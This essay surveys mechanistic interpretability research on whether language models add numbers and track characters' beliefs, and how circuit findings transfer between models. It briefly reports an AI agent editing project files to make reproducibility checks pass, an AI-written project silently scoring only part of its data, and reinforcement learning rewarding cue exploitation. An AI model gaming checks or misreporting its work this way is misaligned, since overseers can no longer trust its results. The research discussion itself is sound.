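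Interchange intervention accuracy can be inflated in the same way. At 8,800 of the 16,489 places, the learned direction produced the desired answer significantly more often than the whole activation did. So a study that reports only the accuracy of a trained direction may overstate how much the model relies on the information at that place.

The excess is often small, though, with a median of 14% of the effect of switching the input. At 4,300 places, the learned direction had an effect even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, but the median effect of the direction there was only 4%. A large effect in both tests is still good evidence that the information at that place matters, and patching the whole activation takes only a few forward passes.

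### Backup components

Dormant pathways make a component look important when it isn't, while backup components make an important component look unimportant. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues, who found that some later components in language models do little until researchers ablate an earlier one, and then perform part of its function.

Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the logit of "basket", and a second head adds nothing. When a researcher removes the first head, the second starts to add 2.5. The logit falls by only 0.5, so the first head seems to matter little, although it normally adds the full 3.

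A backup head becomes active because of the ablation, so a researcher who records only normal runs will not notice it. In ordinary redundancy, by contrast, two heads do the same job all the time. Holding later heads at their original values while removing the first one would show the full drop of 3, which measures what the first head contributes in a normal run. The smaller drop of 0.5 is still a correct measure of how well the model performs without that head.

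Backup components make negative results hard to interpret in tests of whether a model has a capacity. If a researcher removes a head that seems to track John's belief and the model still answers "basket", the model may have been using a surface cue all along, or another head may have taken over the tracking.

### Rerunning published work

These problems can arise even when researchers run their experiments exactly as described, but readers also need to know whether the code runs and gives the reported results. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reads a project's plan and report, runs its code and completes a checklist. Of the 30 mechanistic interpretability projects they tested, more than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion that the results didn't support.

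These figures are weaker evidence about published research than they seem. People wrote only ten of the projects, and an AI agent produced the other 20. The checklist was also strict. A single block of code that didn't run or that repeated another counted as a failure, as did any item that failed even one of three evaluation runs. On average, the projects written by people passed 79% of the checks, and the agent's projects passed about 75%.

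Some failures were serious. One AI-written project claimed that its results "strongly" supported a circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning it favored the wrong answer. Another reported a correlation of 0.66 that became 0.72 on a second attempt, because the agent had scored only the first 20 examples without saying so. A human-written project on erasing concepts from models lacked the code for two of the analyses in its paper.

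The belief-tracking project by Prakash and colleagues was also among the ten. The evaluation found that neither the agent nor the human expert could open one of its notebooks, a file that combines code and results, because a bracket was missing. The error is easy to fix, and Bai and colleagues don't report that any of the project's results failed to replicate. But the notebook covered the experiments on BigToM, which provide the project's only evidence on false beliefs.

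The evaluation also has weaknesses. Only one human expert checked each project, and experts found 20 problems that the agent missed. In early trials, the agent sometimes edited a project's files to make a check pass. Still, the agent found 51 problems that the experts overlooked, mostly in parts of the work that are slow to check by hand.

But rerunning the code can't detect the other errors, because a dormant pathway will respond the same way every time and a flexible map will match an untrained model again.

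### Which conclusions survive

Researchers can show that a model uses a certain route on certain items without explaining the rest of the model. Prakash and colleagues, for example, obtained the answer "beer" by replacing a whole activation, so the answer can't have come from a trained map or an inflated direction. On those items, the model was using a reference to the drink's position in the story, whatever else it was doing.

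Researchers can also show that a rival explanation is false without knowing the right one. The "beer" answer rules out every explanation in which the model has chosen a drink by layer 40, including ones nobody has thought of. A behavioral control likewise rules out every rule that predicts the wrong answer to its item.

Refuting a rival explanation is more secure when an intervention produces a specific answer that the explanation rules out than when the intervention changes nothing. If the rival explanation is that the model looks up its answers using certain attention heads, and removing those heads leaves the answers unchanged, the explanation may be false, or other components may have taken over the heads' role.

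Both kinds of conclusion cover only the items researchers tested. In the example of 100 stories, they might use patching to show that the circuit, rather than a surface cue, produces the model's answers to 16 of the 20 false-belief stories. The model could still be following the cue in the other four.

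## Which mechanisms count as having the capacity

Even if researchers solved all these problems and knew every step by which a model answers every false-belief story, they could still disagree about whether the model tracks beliefs. A complete description of a computation doesn't settle which capacity it amounts to, but the argument for replacing behavioral controls assumes that researchers would recognize the capacity if they found it. Engineers know exactly how a pocket calculator adds, yet people still disagree about whether it can do arithmetic in the sense that a child can, because they disagree about what doing arithmetic requires.

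Some people hold that a system has the capacity if it performs reliably and flexibly, however it does so. Others require the system to reach its answers the way people do. A third group requires the system's internal organization to have certain general properties, whether or not that organization resembles ours.

### Judging by performance

We usually judge what other people can do by their performance. We agree that a colleague can add without examining her brain. The philosopher Michael Dummett applied the same standard to a Martian who learned to speak a human language. He argued that we would have as much right to say the Martian knew the language as we do with a human speaker, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different.

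In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block constructed the best-known counterexample to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block first improved the idea behind the test by treating a system as intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. This version doesn't depend on a judge thinking of clever questions, and it allows for intelligent people who are paralyzed or don't want to answer.

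Block then described a machine that has this capacity but, he thinks, only "the intelligence of a toaster". A person can type only a finite number of different texts in an hour, so a very large team could in principle list every hour-long conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by writing down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next sentence. It repeats this after each of the judge's remarks, using the whole conversation so far, and so can reply sensibly to anything the judge types.

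Block argues that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, even though people built it. This is his reply to the objection that every program owes its intelligence to its programmers. If the table machine makes a pun, by contrast, someone on the team thought of that pun. Block adds that the table machine would be just as unintelligent if its table had come into existence by accident, because it is unintelligent due to how little processing it does.

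Block himself considers the objection that nobody could build this machine. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Suppose that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. The number of possible conversations is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how long a test such a machine could pass, given the physical limits on storing and moving information. He gives the answer in *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) as no more than a few seconds.

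Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence is defined as the capacity to reply sensibly, then even an imaginary machine with that capacity and no intelligence shows that the definition is wrong. This is a good reply to someone who offers a definition, but a psychological tester needs evidence, so it matters which machines can exist. A tester can rule out a lookup table if the subject performs in a way that no such table could.

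Whether a test can rule out a lookup table depends on how many different questions it could include. A table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 300 has 90,601 entries, which would fit easily on a phone. A table for numbers of up to 20 digits would need 10²⁰ × 10²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ entries, far more than any computer can store. If a program adds randomly chosen 20-digit numbers correctly, testers therefore know without looking inside that it isn't using such a table. Most psychological tests are small enough for a table to cover. Shieber's argument applies to long, open-ended conversations, but a machine could easily store the answers to questions about forty short stories.

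Ruling out a table also doesn't show what the system does instead. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed adding to the definition a condition that the system give its sensible replies without a search that grows exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block points out that this makes internal processing part of the definition, as Block himself had argued it should be. He also finds the condition hard to state. A cleverly compressed table might qualify if a system only has to postpone the exponential growth for long enough, but people might not qualify if it has to avoid the growth altogether, because human thinking may only postpone it too.

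Block also describes a machine without this growth. It replies as you would by computing the movements of all the particles in your body, and it uses the same equations whether the conversation lasts an hour or a decade. He thinks this machine is arguably not intelligent either, but admits that his argument is incomplete. The example is much less convincing than the table, because a simulation that detailed would reproduce the workings of your brain, including whatever makes you intelligent.

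Shieber accepts that intelligence may logically require more than passing a Turing test, but argues that the test can reveal whether a machine meets the extra conditions. This is the most defensible way to argue from performance. It treats performance as evidence about the mechanism, so it still needs an account of which mechanisms count.

### Requiring the human algorithm

The best argument for requiring the human algorithm comes from how scientific words work. Pyrite looks like gold but isn't gold, because it has a different composition. Hilary Putnam argued that words for natural kinds generally work this way, and Block applies the idea to intelligence. If "working memory" likewise names a process that psychologists have found in people, then a system that gets the same scores by a different process doesn't have working memory. The requirement also has a practical basis, because psychologists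 learned from people how working memory develops and what disrupts it, and they have little reason to expect the same of a system that works differently.

But Block doesn't think intelligence requires the human process. He imagines Martians who trade with us, contribute to our journals and enjoy our movies. Psychologists discover that Martians and humans think differently. For example, one species might draw inferences directly from sentences, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent. His argument requires only that some kinds of processing, such as looking up every reply in a table, don't count. He admits he can't say much about what the table machine lacks, beyond a certain "richness" of processing.

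Millière and Rathkopf make a similar charge about language models. They define "mechanistic chauvinism" as the tendency to treat any substantial difference between a model's strategy and the human one as evidence that the model's solution isn't general. They summarize this attitude as "all cognitive kinds are *human* cognitive kinds".

They classify mechanistic chauvinism as one form of anthropocentric bias, which is the use of human standards without a good reason. The other form is auxiliary oversight, the assumption that a model that fails a test must lack the capacity. In one of their examples, Hu and Frank tested whether models are sensitive to grammar by asking them which sentence was better English in pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Hu and Frank also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two sentences, which often gave better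 results. The question had required an explicit judgment about grammar, which is a different ability from being sensitive to it.

The charge of chauvinism is fair against someone who assumes that an unfamiliar method can't be general, but weaker against someone who accepts that the model's method is general and asks whether it is the process psychologists study in people. Millière and Rathkopf think human capacities should guide the search for capacities in models, but that a model's capacity need not match a human one to count. They expect that research may eventually produce new categories, better suited to explaining what machines do well and badly. A psychologist could accept all of this and still say that a model with a capacity in one of these new categories doesn't have working memory.

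A bigger difficulty is that there may be no single human algorithm that a model could be required to use. Most adults remember that 6 × 7 is 42. They might work out 99 + 47 as 100 + 46, and add 368 and 457 column by column. They can also reject 94 as the answer to 36 + 59 without adding anything, because an even number plus an odd number is odd. Beckmann and Queloz note that cognitive psychologists have found a similar mixture in human thinking generally, in which people rely heavily on shortcuts and different processes compete in parallel. So a model's use of heuristics doesn't by itself show that it can't add, since most adults use them too and can add.

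Still, adults and Llama3-8B use their heuristics differently. An adult who runs out of shortcuts can fall back on the column method or use it to check an answer. Beckmann and Queloz argue that people are distinctive because they can override their heuristics and look for a few principles that explain many facts. Nikankin and colleagues found no general method that Llama3-8B could fall back on within a single forward pass. The model also combines its heuristics to produce an answer, whereas an adult can simply remember that 6 × 7 is 42. Requiring a model to use the human algorithm for arithmetic would therefore mean requiring a similar set of methods and similar control over them, which is much harder to check than a match with one algorithm.

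The requirement is even harder to apply to beliefs. The debate about chimpanzees stalled because the parties had never agreed on what it takes to represent a mental state. Researchers can't compare a model's method with the human one until they know how people infer what someone believes from what that person saw.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz propose requirements for understanding that a system could meet without working the way humans do. They start from the idea, common in philosophy, that understanding consists of grasping connections, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding by what the system connects.

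A model with conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. The main evidence that models do this is a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in several languages, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature affects what Claude writes, but such an extreme setting is weak evidence of how Claude normally uses it.

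State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, and may also involve updating them. Beckmann and Queloz rely on Othello-GPT as evidence of updating. Li and colleagues withheld from its training all games that began with one particular move, about a quarter of the possible games. The model still predicted legal moves in those games, so it wasn't repeating memorized games. Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes could recover the board if the squares were labeled "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Near the end of a game, the model seemed to rely less on its representation of the board. They suggested that simpler rules take less computation once few squares are left.

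Principled understanding goes further and replaces a collection of facts with one compact procedure that produces them all. The example is the small transformer that replaced its memorized sums in modular addition with a method based on rotations. Training penalized large parameters, which favored a compact method over a table. Beckmann and Queloz don't count induction heads as principled understanding, because continuing a repeated pattern doesn't unify a set of facts.

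Block's machine has a separate entry for each conversation. The tiers suggest that it lacks connections between these entries, such as between two about the same bridge. This description is more informative than saying the machine lacks "richness", and researchers can look for such connections in a real network.

A large model usually contains many kinds of mechanism, which Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix". When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway promotes sports in general and another links Jordan's name to basketball. They also cite Merullo and colleagues, who removed the parts of a model that matter only for a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically.

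In such a mix, a worse mechanism can override a good one. In studies of syllogisms, researchers found a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to its content can overwhelm it. The model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument if it starts from an absurd premise such as "All apples are vegetations". Millière and Rathkopf describe similar cases in arithmetic as "mechanistic interference", in which a model is competent but another process disrupts its performance. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that such a model doesn't deserve the trust we give to a person who understands the principle. These positions are compatible, because a model can contain a sound procedure for logic and still be unreliable at it. Testers who say that a model "has logical reasoning" therefore need to make clear whether they mean that it contains such a procedure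 or that it reasons reliably.

### Four conditions for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four conditions that a representation inside a model has to meet to count as the model's own belief about the world. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about things we should expect the model to know. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but this is harder to check, and true beliefs, rather than merely reasonable ones, would explain why a model performs well.

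Coherence requires the representation to assign consistent probabilities. If it gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1, and rephrasing a sentence shouldn't change its probability. Researchers can test this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" should still add up to about 1.

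Uniformity requires that researchers can read the representation in the same way whatever the subject, so that a method developed on cities also works on plants. Use requires the model to rely on the representation in producing its output. Suppose a model is asked whether to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone in the rain, and it recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false, and it recommends the newspaper instead. This would be evidence of use, because someone who falsely believed that umbrellas don't help would also be expected to choose the newspaper, which gives at least some cover.

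No condition is enough by itself. The first two examples below come from Herrmann and Levinstein, and the other two from the experiments on truth probes described earlier.

| Condition | What could meet it without being a belief |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | A record of what the scientific community accepts, if the test uses only settled facts |
| Coherence | A record of what is true in some other possible world |
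| Uniformity | The general truth direction that Ying and colleagues could read in every domain but that the model apparently didn't use |
| Use | The direction Marks and Tegmark found from likely and unlikely text, which changed the model's judgments of truth |

Uniformity is the most questionable condition. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic, since a representation that took a different form for every topic would be of little use for interpreting the model. They accept that what counts as uniform will change as methods improve, and that a model could have beliefs in some sense even if it tracked the truth in different ways for different topics. This makes sense for deciding when it is useful to talk about beliefs, but a psychologist who asks whether a model has a capacity usually expects the answer to depend on the model and not on the available probes.

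These conditions are about a model's own beliefs, but they can be adapted to a model's record of what a character believes. In the experiments by Prakash and colleagues, Llama-3-70B-Instruct was accurate and used the record to answer questions about belief, but the experiments didn't test whether it used the record to predict what the character would do. The evidence on uniformity was mixed, because the model seemed to follow the same steps in both sets of stories but along very different directions. The experiments provide little evidence about coherence, which requires the model to give consistent answers to related questions, such as whether Carla thinks the cup is empty and whether she thinks it holds coffee.

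### Verdicts on two mechanisms

The table shows how each requirement applies to the heuristics Llama3-8B uses for arithmetic and the lookbacks Llama-3-70B-Instruct uses to answer questions about characters' beliefs.

| Requirement | Can Llama3-8B add? | Can Llama-3-70B-Instruct track beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable, flexible performance | Yes, up to 300, where it gets 97% of additions right. The study didn't test larger numbers. | Yes in simple stories with two characters. No when there are three and the story says who can see whom. |
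| The human algorithm | Probably not. People use shortcuts too, but can fall back on a general method. | Unknown, because researchers don't know the human algorithm. |
| Organization with general properties | Partly. Its neurons respond to general properties of numbers, but no compact procedure seems to unify them. | Partly. The steps work whatever the names and drinks are, but they may record events, not beliefs. |

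The verdicts on organization are the least stable. Beckmann and Queloz first list studies of ordinary addition among the circuits that support the idea of principled understanding in real language models, and later use the same studies to illustrate a "bag of tricks". Both uses can be right, since a model may combine a principled method with tricks, but then their tiers don't give a clear verdict on this case. The verdict would improve if the model first built a single representation of the sum, as GPT-J seems to do with its helix, and the heuristics only read the answer from it.

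The lookbacks fall between tiers. Like induction heads, they retrieve information by a procedure that doesn't depend on the particular words, though that isn't enough for principled understanding. They also keep track of facts about the story, which is closer to what Othello-GPT does. But in the main set of stories, nobody changes a container's contents after filling it, so those stories don't test whether the model would update its record.

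### How much generalization is enough

The conclusion that Llama3-8B can add covers only numbers up to 300, but people also fail at long sums when they have to do them in their heads. The usual response is to set aside limits on memory and attention, because someone who knows the column method could add numbers of any length with enough paper and time.

Block discusses the same response as applied to conversation. A defender of the Turing test could say that people with unlimited memories and lifespans would be able to go on talking indefinitely, while the table would still run out. Block accepts this, but he points out that the defender is then no longer judging by behavior alone, because saying what people could do without their limits requires saying which of their mental mechanisms would stay the same.

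A similar question arises for models. Millière and Rathkopf define competence by what a system could do under ideal conditions. They describe an experimental model by Geiping and colleagues that can repeat an internal computation before it answers. The model read a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in mason jars and then needed larger jars, and it had to say what was too big. It favored "jars" after a few repetitions and the right answer, "glow sticks", after more. Its parameters did not change, so a tester who allowed only a few repetitions would have underestimated the model.

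Llama3-8B can't repeat a computation in this way, and its heuristics for results between 150 and 180 don't help with a sum in the millions. But if it can write out its steps, it might need only small sums and a record of what to carry. Heuristics that cover every pair of digits would then be enough to add numbers of any length, provided the model keeps the digits aligned. So the same heuristics could give the model a limited ability to add in a single pass and a general ability when it reasons in writing. Anyone who judges capacity by performance has to decide which limits to remove, and needs to know something about the mechanism to predict how the model would perform without them.

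### Whether the mechanism must be specific

The model could use the lookbacks equally well to answer the question "What did Carla put in the cup?", and the routers that Steele and colleagues found seem to process beliefs much like paintings and memories. If only performance matters, this generality is no objection, just as an adult who uses the same arithmetic for money and for distances can still count money.

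A better argument for requiring something specific to beliefs is that people form beliefs by seeing, hearing and inferring things, and act on what they believe, while paintings do none of this. A model that handled beliefs exactly as it handles paintings could report that the cup is blue according to Anna, just as it can report that the cup is blue in the picture, without being able to work out how Anna came to believe this or what she will do next.

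But this doesn't require every part of the mechanism to be specific. A model could store and retrieve beliefs with general machinery, as long as it could derive what a character believes from what the character saw, and what the character will do from that belief. In the lookback experiments, Prakash and colleagues were least able to explain the step from seeing to believing. Finding out what that step retrieves would therefore tell us more about whether the model tracks beliefs than another demonstration that it can retrieve the right drink.

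One objection is that people may also use general machinery, such as ordinary knowledge about causes, to infer what someone believes from what that person has seen. If they do, requiring a mechanism specific to beliefs would exclude people as well. A model would then only need to make the right inferences about beliefs, even if it used the same machinery for everything else.

### An ability or a shared process

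Much of the remaining disagreement comes from two meanings of "capacity", which can be either an ability to do something under certain conditions or a process that people have and a model might share. The evidence shows that Llama3-8B has the ability to add numbers up to 300, but not that it adds the way people do.

Which sense matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. A company that wants an assistant to track what each person in a meeting has been told needs it to have the ability, and needs to know where that ability stops. A psychologist who uses a model to study how children come to understand false beliefs needs the model and the children to share a process, because otherwise the model's development may not be evidence about the children's. A teacher who knows that a pupil adds column by column can predict that sums with several carries will be harder. The same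 prediction might fail for Llama3-8B, because whether it gets a sum right depends on how strongly its heuristics promote the correct answer.

A claim about a shared process also has to specify the level of detail. Millière and Rathkopf recommend comparing people and models at the level of algorithms, since no computer could have a human capacity if the definition included its physical implementation in a brain. But an algorithm can be described in more or less detail. People and Llama-3-70B-Instruct may both remember who put what where and retrieve it when someone asks, without both numbering the characters and containers in order of appearance to do so.

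## From small open models to frontier models

The question of how much detail has to match also comes up when researchers compare two language models. Most of the circuits described so far come from open-weight models, whose parameters are public, and many of those models are small. But the test scores people argue about usually come from frontier models, the most capable of their time, whose parameters are usually secret. To apply a finding from an open-weight model to a frontier model, researchers need to know what would count as the same circuit in the frontier model, and they need a reason to expect it there.

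### When two circuits are the same

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that researchers always study particular models, each with its own architecture, random starting parameters and training data. When they find a circuit in GPT-2, they usually want to draw a conclusion about language models in general, but they rarely specify which population of models they mean or explain why the ones they studied should represent it.

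Comparing exact locations can't show whether two models share a circuit. A layer adds up the outputs of all its attention heads, so the order of the heads makes no difference, and head 7 in one model has no special relation to head 7 in another. Trott proposes five axes on which circuits in different models can correspond, inspired by the ways neuroscientists classify cells.

| Axis | Two circuits correspond if |
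|---|---|
| Functional | their components do the same job, wherever they are |
| Developmental | they form at about the same point in training |
| Positional | they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Relational | their components interact with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | they occupy similar regions of the space of parameters or activations |

Trott regards a match on the functional axis as the minimum, while matches on the other axes give more confidence that the circuits are the same. Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, match across models on several axes. Researchers have found them in models of many sizes, at similar stages of training and similar relative depths, and they work together with heads that attend to the previous token. Trott suggests they are good candidates for a general mechanism because their function concerns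 the tokens themselves and directly helps a model predict text. A circuit for tracking beliefs is a less obvious candidate, since belief is a human category and a model might predict most stories well without such a circuit.

Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on heads that attend to the previous token. The test used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and nine versions of each size, trained from different random seeds. At 16 points in training, Trott measured how each head distributed its attention while the model read English stories:

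score of a head = average weight it puts on the token just before the current one

A head that put weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on the previous token at three positions would score 0.8.

In all four sizes, the highest score rose sharply at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens of training. A curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the highest score across all the models. In larger models, the score started rising slightly earlier and reached higher values. The location of these heads was much less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and their locations had little in common across sizes.

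Trott chose an easy case, with a simple pattern and closely related models, because findings that didn't generalize there would be unlikely to generalize elsewhere. The experiment also measured only where the heads attend, so it doesn't establish that they serve the same function in every model. Someone who finds such a head in layer 3 of one model can expect a retrained copy to have one too, but would have to search for it.

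### From smaller models to larger ones

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used interventions to study function. They followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through training on 300 billion tokens, and looked for the circuits that perform four simple tasks. In one task, the model has to choose the name that occurs only once in a sentence like the earlier one about Juana and Kristi. At each stage of training, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

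Individual heads changed jobs during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying the right name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model went on giving the right answers. To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step in it depended on the heads that were supposed to carry it out:

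importance = (effect of ablating those heads) / (effect of ablating all heads that could affect the step)

This measure stayed fairly stable in every model tested. It was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the answer. The larger models used nearly the same algorithm, but had one type of head that the 160-million-parameter model lacked.

So the algorithm was more stable than the parts that carried it out. But an importance of 60%, for example, means that heads outside the proposed algorithm account for 40% of the effect, and those heads could differ between models. The Pythia models also share an architecture and training data, and the tasks were easy enough for small models. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks allow a wider range of algorithms and may not show the same stability.

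Some abilities can't be studied in small models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) examined how Google DeepMind's Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. They scored three sizes of the model both by the letter it chose and by the answer text to which it gave the highest probability. Random guessing would get about 25% of the questions right.

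| Parameters | Right letter | Right text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model apparently knew some of the answers but could not match them to their letters, so studying that model could not have revealed the mechanism for choosing a letter. Lieberum and colleagues add that the ability may appear late only because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, so model size may not be the cause.

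Lieberum and colleagues found that existing methods worked on the largest Chinchilla model. Of its 5,200 attention heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80% of the direct positive effect on the correct answer's letter. Some of these heads attended to the correct letter and copied it. They seemed to find it partly by its place in the list, which resembles the order tags that Prakash and colleagues later found in models processing stories about beliefs. But when Lieberum and colleagues replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, their explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did.

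More recent work tries to predict a larger model's circuits from those of a smaller one. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) reports that this often works across two model families and six tasks. The predicted circuit was sometimes more faithful than one found directly in the larger model, though results were worse for harder pairs of models. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for modular arithmetic in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families and finds them 52–82% similar in structure.

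Models can give similar experimental results without sharing a circuit. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar" but which first requires identifying the main character, Simba. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with those from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The models then began their answers with the intermediate step, here "Simba", for 9 of 11 questions in Qwen, 9 of 11 in Llama and 8 of 10 in Gemma. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never switched an answer.

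But Yavuz selected the neurons separately for each question in each model, and neurons selected for one question had much weaker effects on others. In 17 of the 28 cases where patching all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate step, patching either of two separate subsets of them was enough. The results show that a few neurons can redirect an answer in all three families, which is a much weaker finding than a shared circuit.

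Even within one model, a circuit may not work on a slightly different version of a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same task. One of the tasks is tracking which things in a text belong together, which the belief stories also require. In only 43 of 136 pairs of variants did each circuit work on the other variant's items. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did.

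Prakash and colleagues found evidence of lookbacks in all three models they examined. If only 37% of language models used lookbacks, there would still be about a 5% chance that all three models in a random sample used them (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The sample also wasn't random, because they chose the three models that did well on their stories, and two of those are Llama models. A general reason to expect models to become alike would better support extending the finding to other models than a few more cases would.

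### Do better models become more alike?

Huh and colleagues proposed such a reason in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if their architectures or training data differ, or one learns from text and another from images. Trott points out that if this is right, larger and better models might also converge on similar mechanisms. Findings would then carry over most reliably between the most capable models, which outsiders can't inspect.

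Barez and colleagues distinguish two versions of the idea and find more support for the weak one, in which models converge on the same algorithms but may encode the information differently. In the strong version, the representations converge too. If only the weak version holds, researchers who know how one model tracks beliefs may know which steps to look for in another, but they would have to find the relevant directions again.

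Researchers can't compare the activations of two models number by number, because the numbers have no common meaning. They compare how each model relates inputs to one another. One measure finds the k inputs whose activations are closest to those of a given input, in each model:

overlap = (nearest neighbors that both models share) / k

If 7 of the 10 sentences nearest to "The cat is in the basket" are the same in both models, the overlap is 0.7. Global measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), instead compare the similarities among all the inputs at once.

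*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that such scores can rise with a model's size even if the representations are no more alike. One cause is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, while two with 80 layers each give 6,400, so the best match between the larger models tends to be higher by chance. Gröger and colleagues estimated the effect of chance by shuffling the inputs so that they no longer corresponded between models. Once they corrected for it, most of the convergence on global measures disappeared. Inputs that were neighbors in one model still tended to be neighbors in the other, but the distances between them did not match.

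*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the correction may have removed the global trend, because it was applied to the best match across layers. If so, global convergence remains an open question.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) raises a more serious problem for transferring a mechanism. In models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, agreement was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning fails. Models with random parameters were also more alike than trained ones (a CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612), so a high score may reflect a shared architecture more than anything the models have learned. These figures don't rule out convergence, since models might grow apart early in training and become more alike as they improve. But two models can represent a story in much the same way and still compute different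 things from it. For example, a model that tracks beliefs and one that looks up similar stories would both need to represent similar stories alike.

### What a causal claim has to specify

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that many interpretability claims fail to generalize because they go beyond the evidence. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they distinguish three kinds of claims, which they illustrate with a model that refuses harmful requests. An associational claim, for example that certain activations predict a refusal, requires only a probe. An interventional claim, for example that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, requires patching or another intervention. A counterfactual claim is about a single case, for example that the model would have refused a particular prompt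 it answered if an activation had been different.

Evidence for one kind of claim doesn't establish another. Changing a model's activations may succeed on the tested prompts, but that doesn't show that it would work against a new way of tricking the model. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could take about half to mean more than the method supports. That count depends on how one reads common verbs such as "encodes".

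Joshi and colleagues want researchers to specify the quantity they are estimating, the interventions that define it, and the explanations their evidence can't distinguish. Those explanations depend on what varies in the data. For example, if the mood of a text always changes with its topic, no analysis of those texts can separate the two. The belief stories without visibility sentences have the same problem, because Carla's belief about a container changes only when her actions change.

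The theory of transportability covers when a causal effect measured in one setting applies in another. In a simple case, the effect depends on the type of item, and the settings differ only in how common each type is:

effect in the new setting = sum over types of (effect for that type × share of that type in the new setting)

Suppose a patch switches the answer in 95% of stories with two characters and 40% of stories with three. If 90% of the test stories have two characters and the rest have three, the average success rate is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 ≈ 0.90. In a new set where only 30% have two characters, the average should be 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.4 ≈ 0.57.

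The calculation assumes that the effect for each type stays the same. This is often reasonable for new stories given to the same model, and researchers can check it on a few of them. They can't assume it for a different model, because it is what they are trying to find out. They need either an experiment on that model or independent evidence that it works the same way as the first.

### What changes in a frontier model

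Frontier models also undergo training that most of these studies don't cover. Pythia models learn only to predict text. Developers of frontier models add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever led to a rewarded result. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training can strengthen any method of reaching it, including one that exploits a cue in the task. Tigges and colleagues did not study this kind of training, so the stability they found may not last through it.

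A chain of thought makes the computation much longer. If a false-belief story has 100 tokens and the model has 80 layers, researchers can patch at 8,000 combinations of token and layer. If the model writes 10,000 tokens before it answers, that adds 800,000 more.

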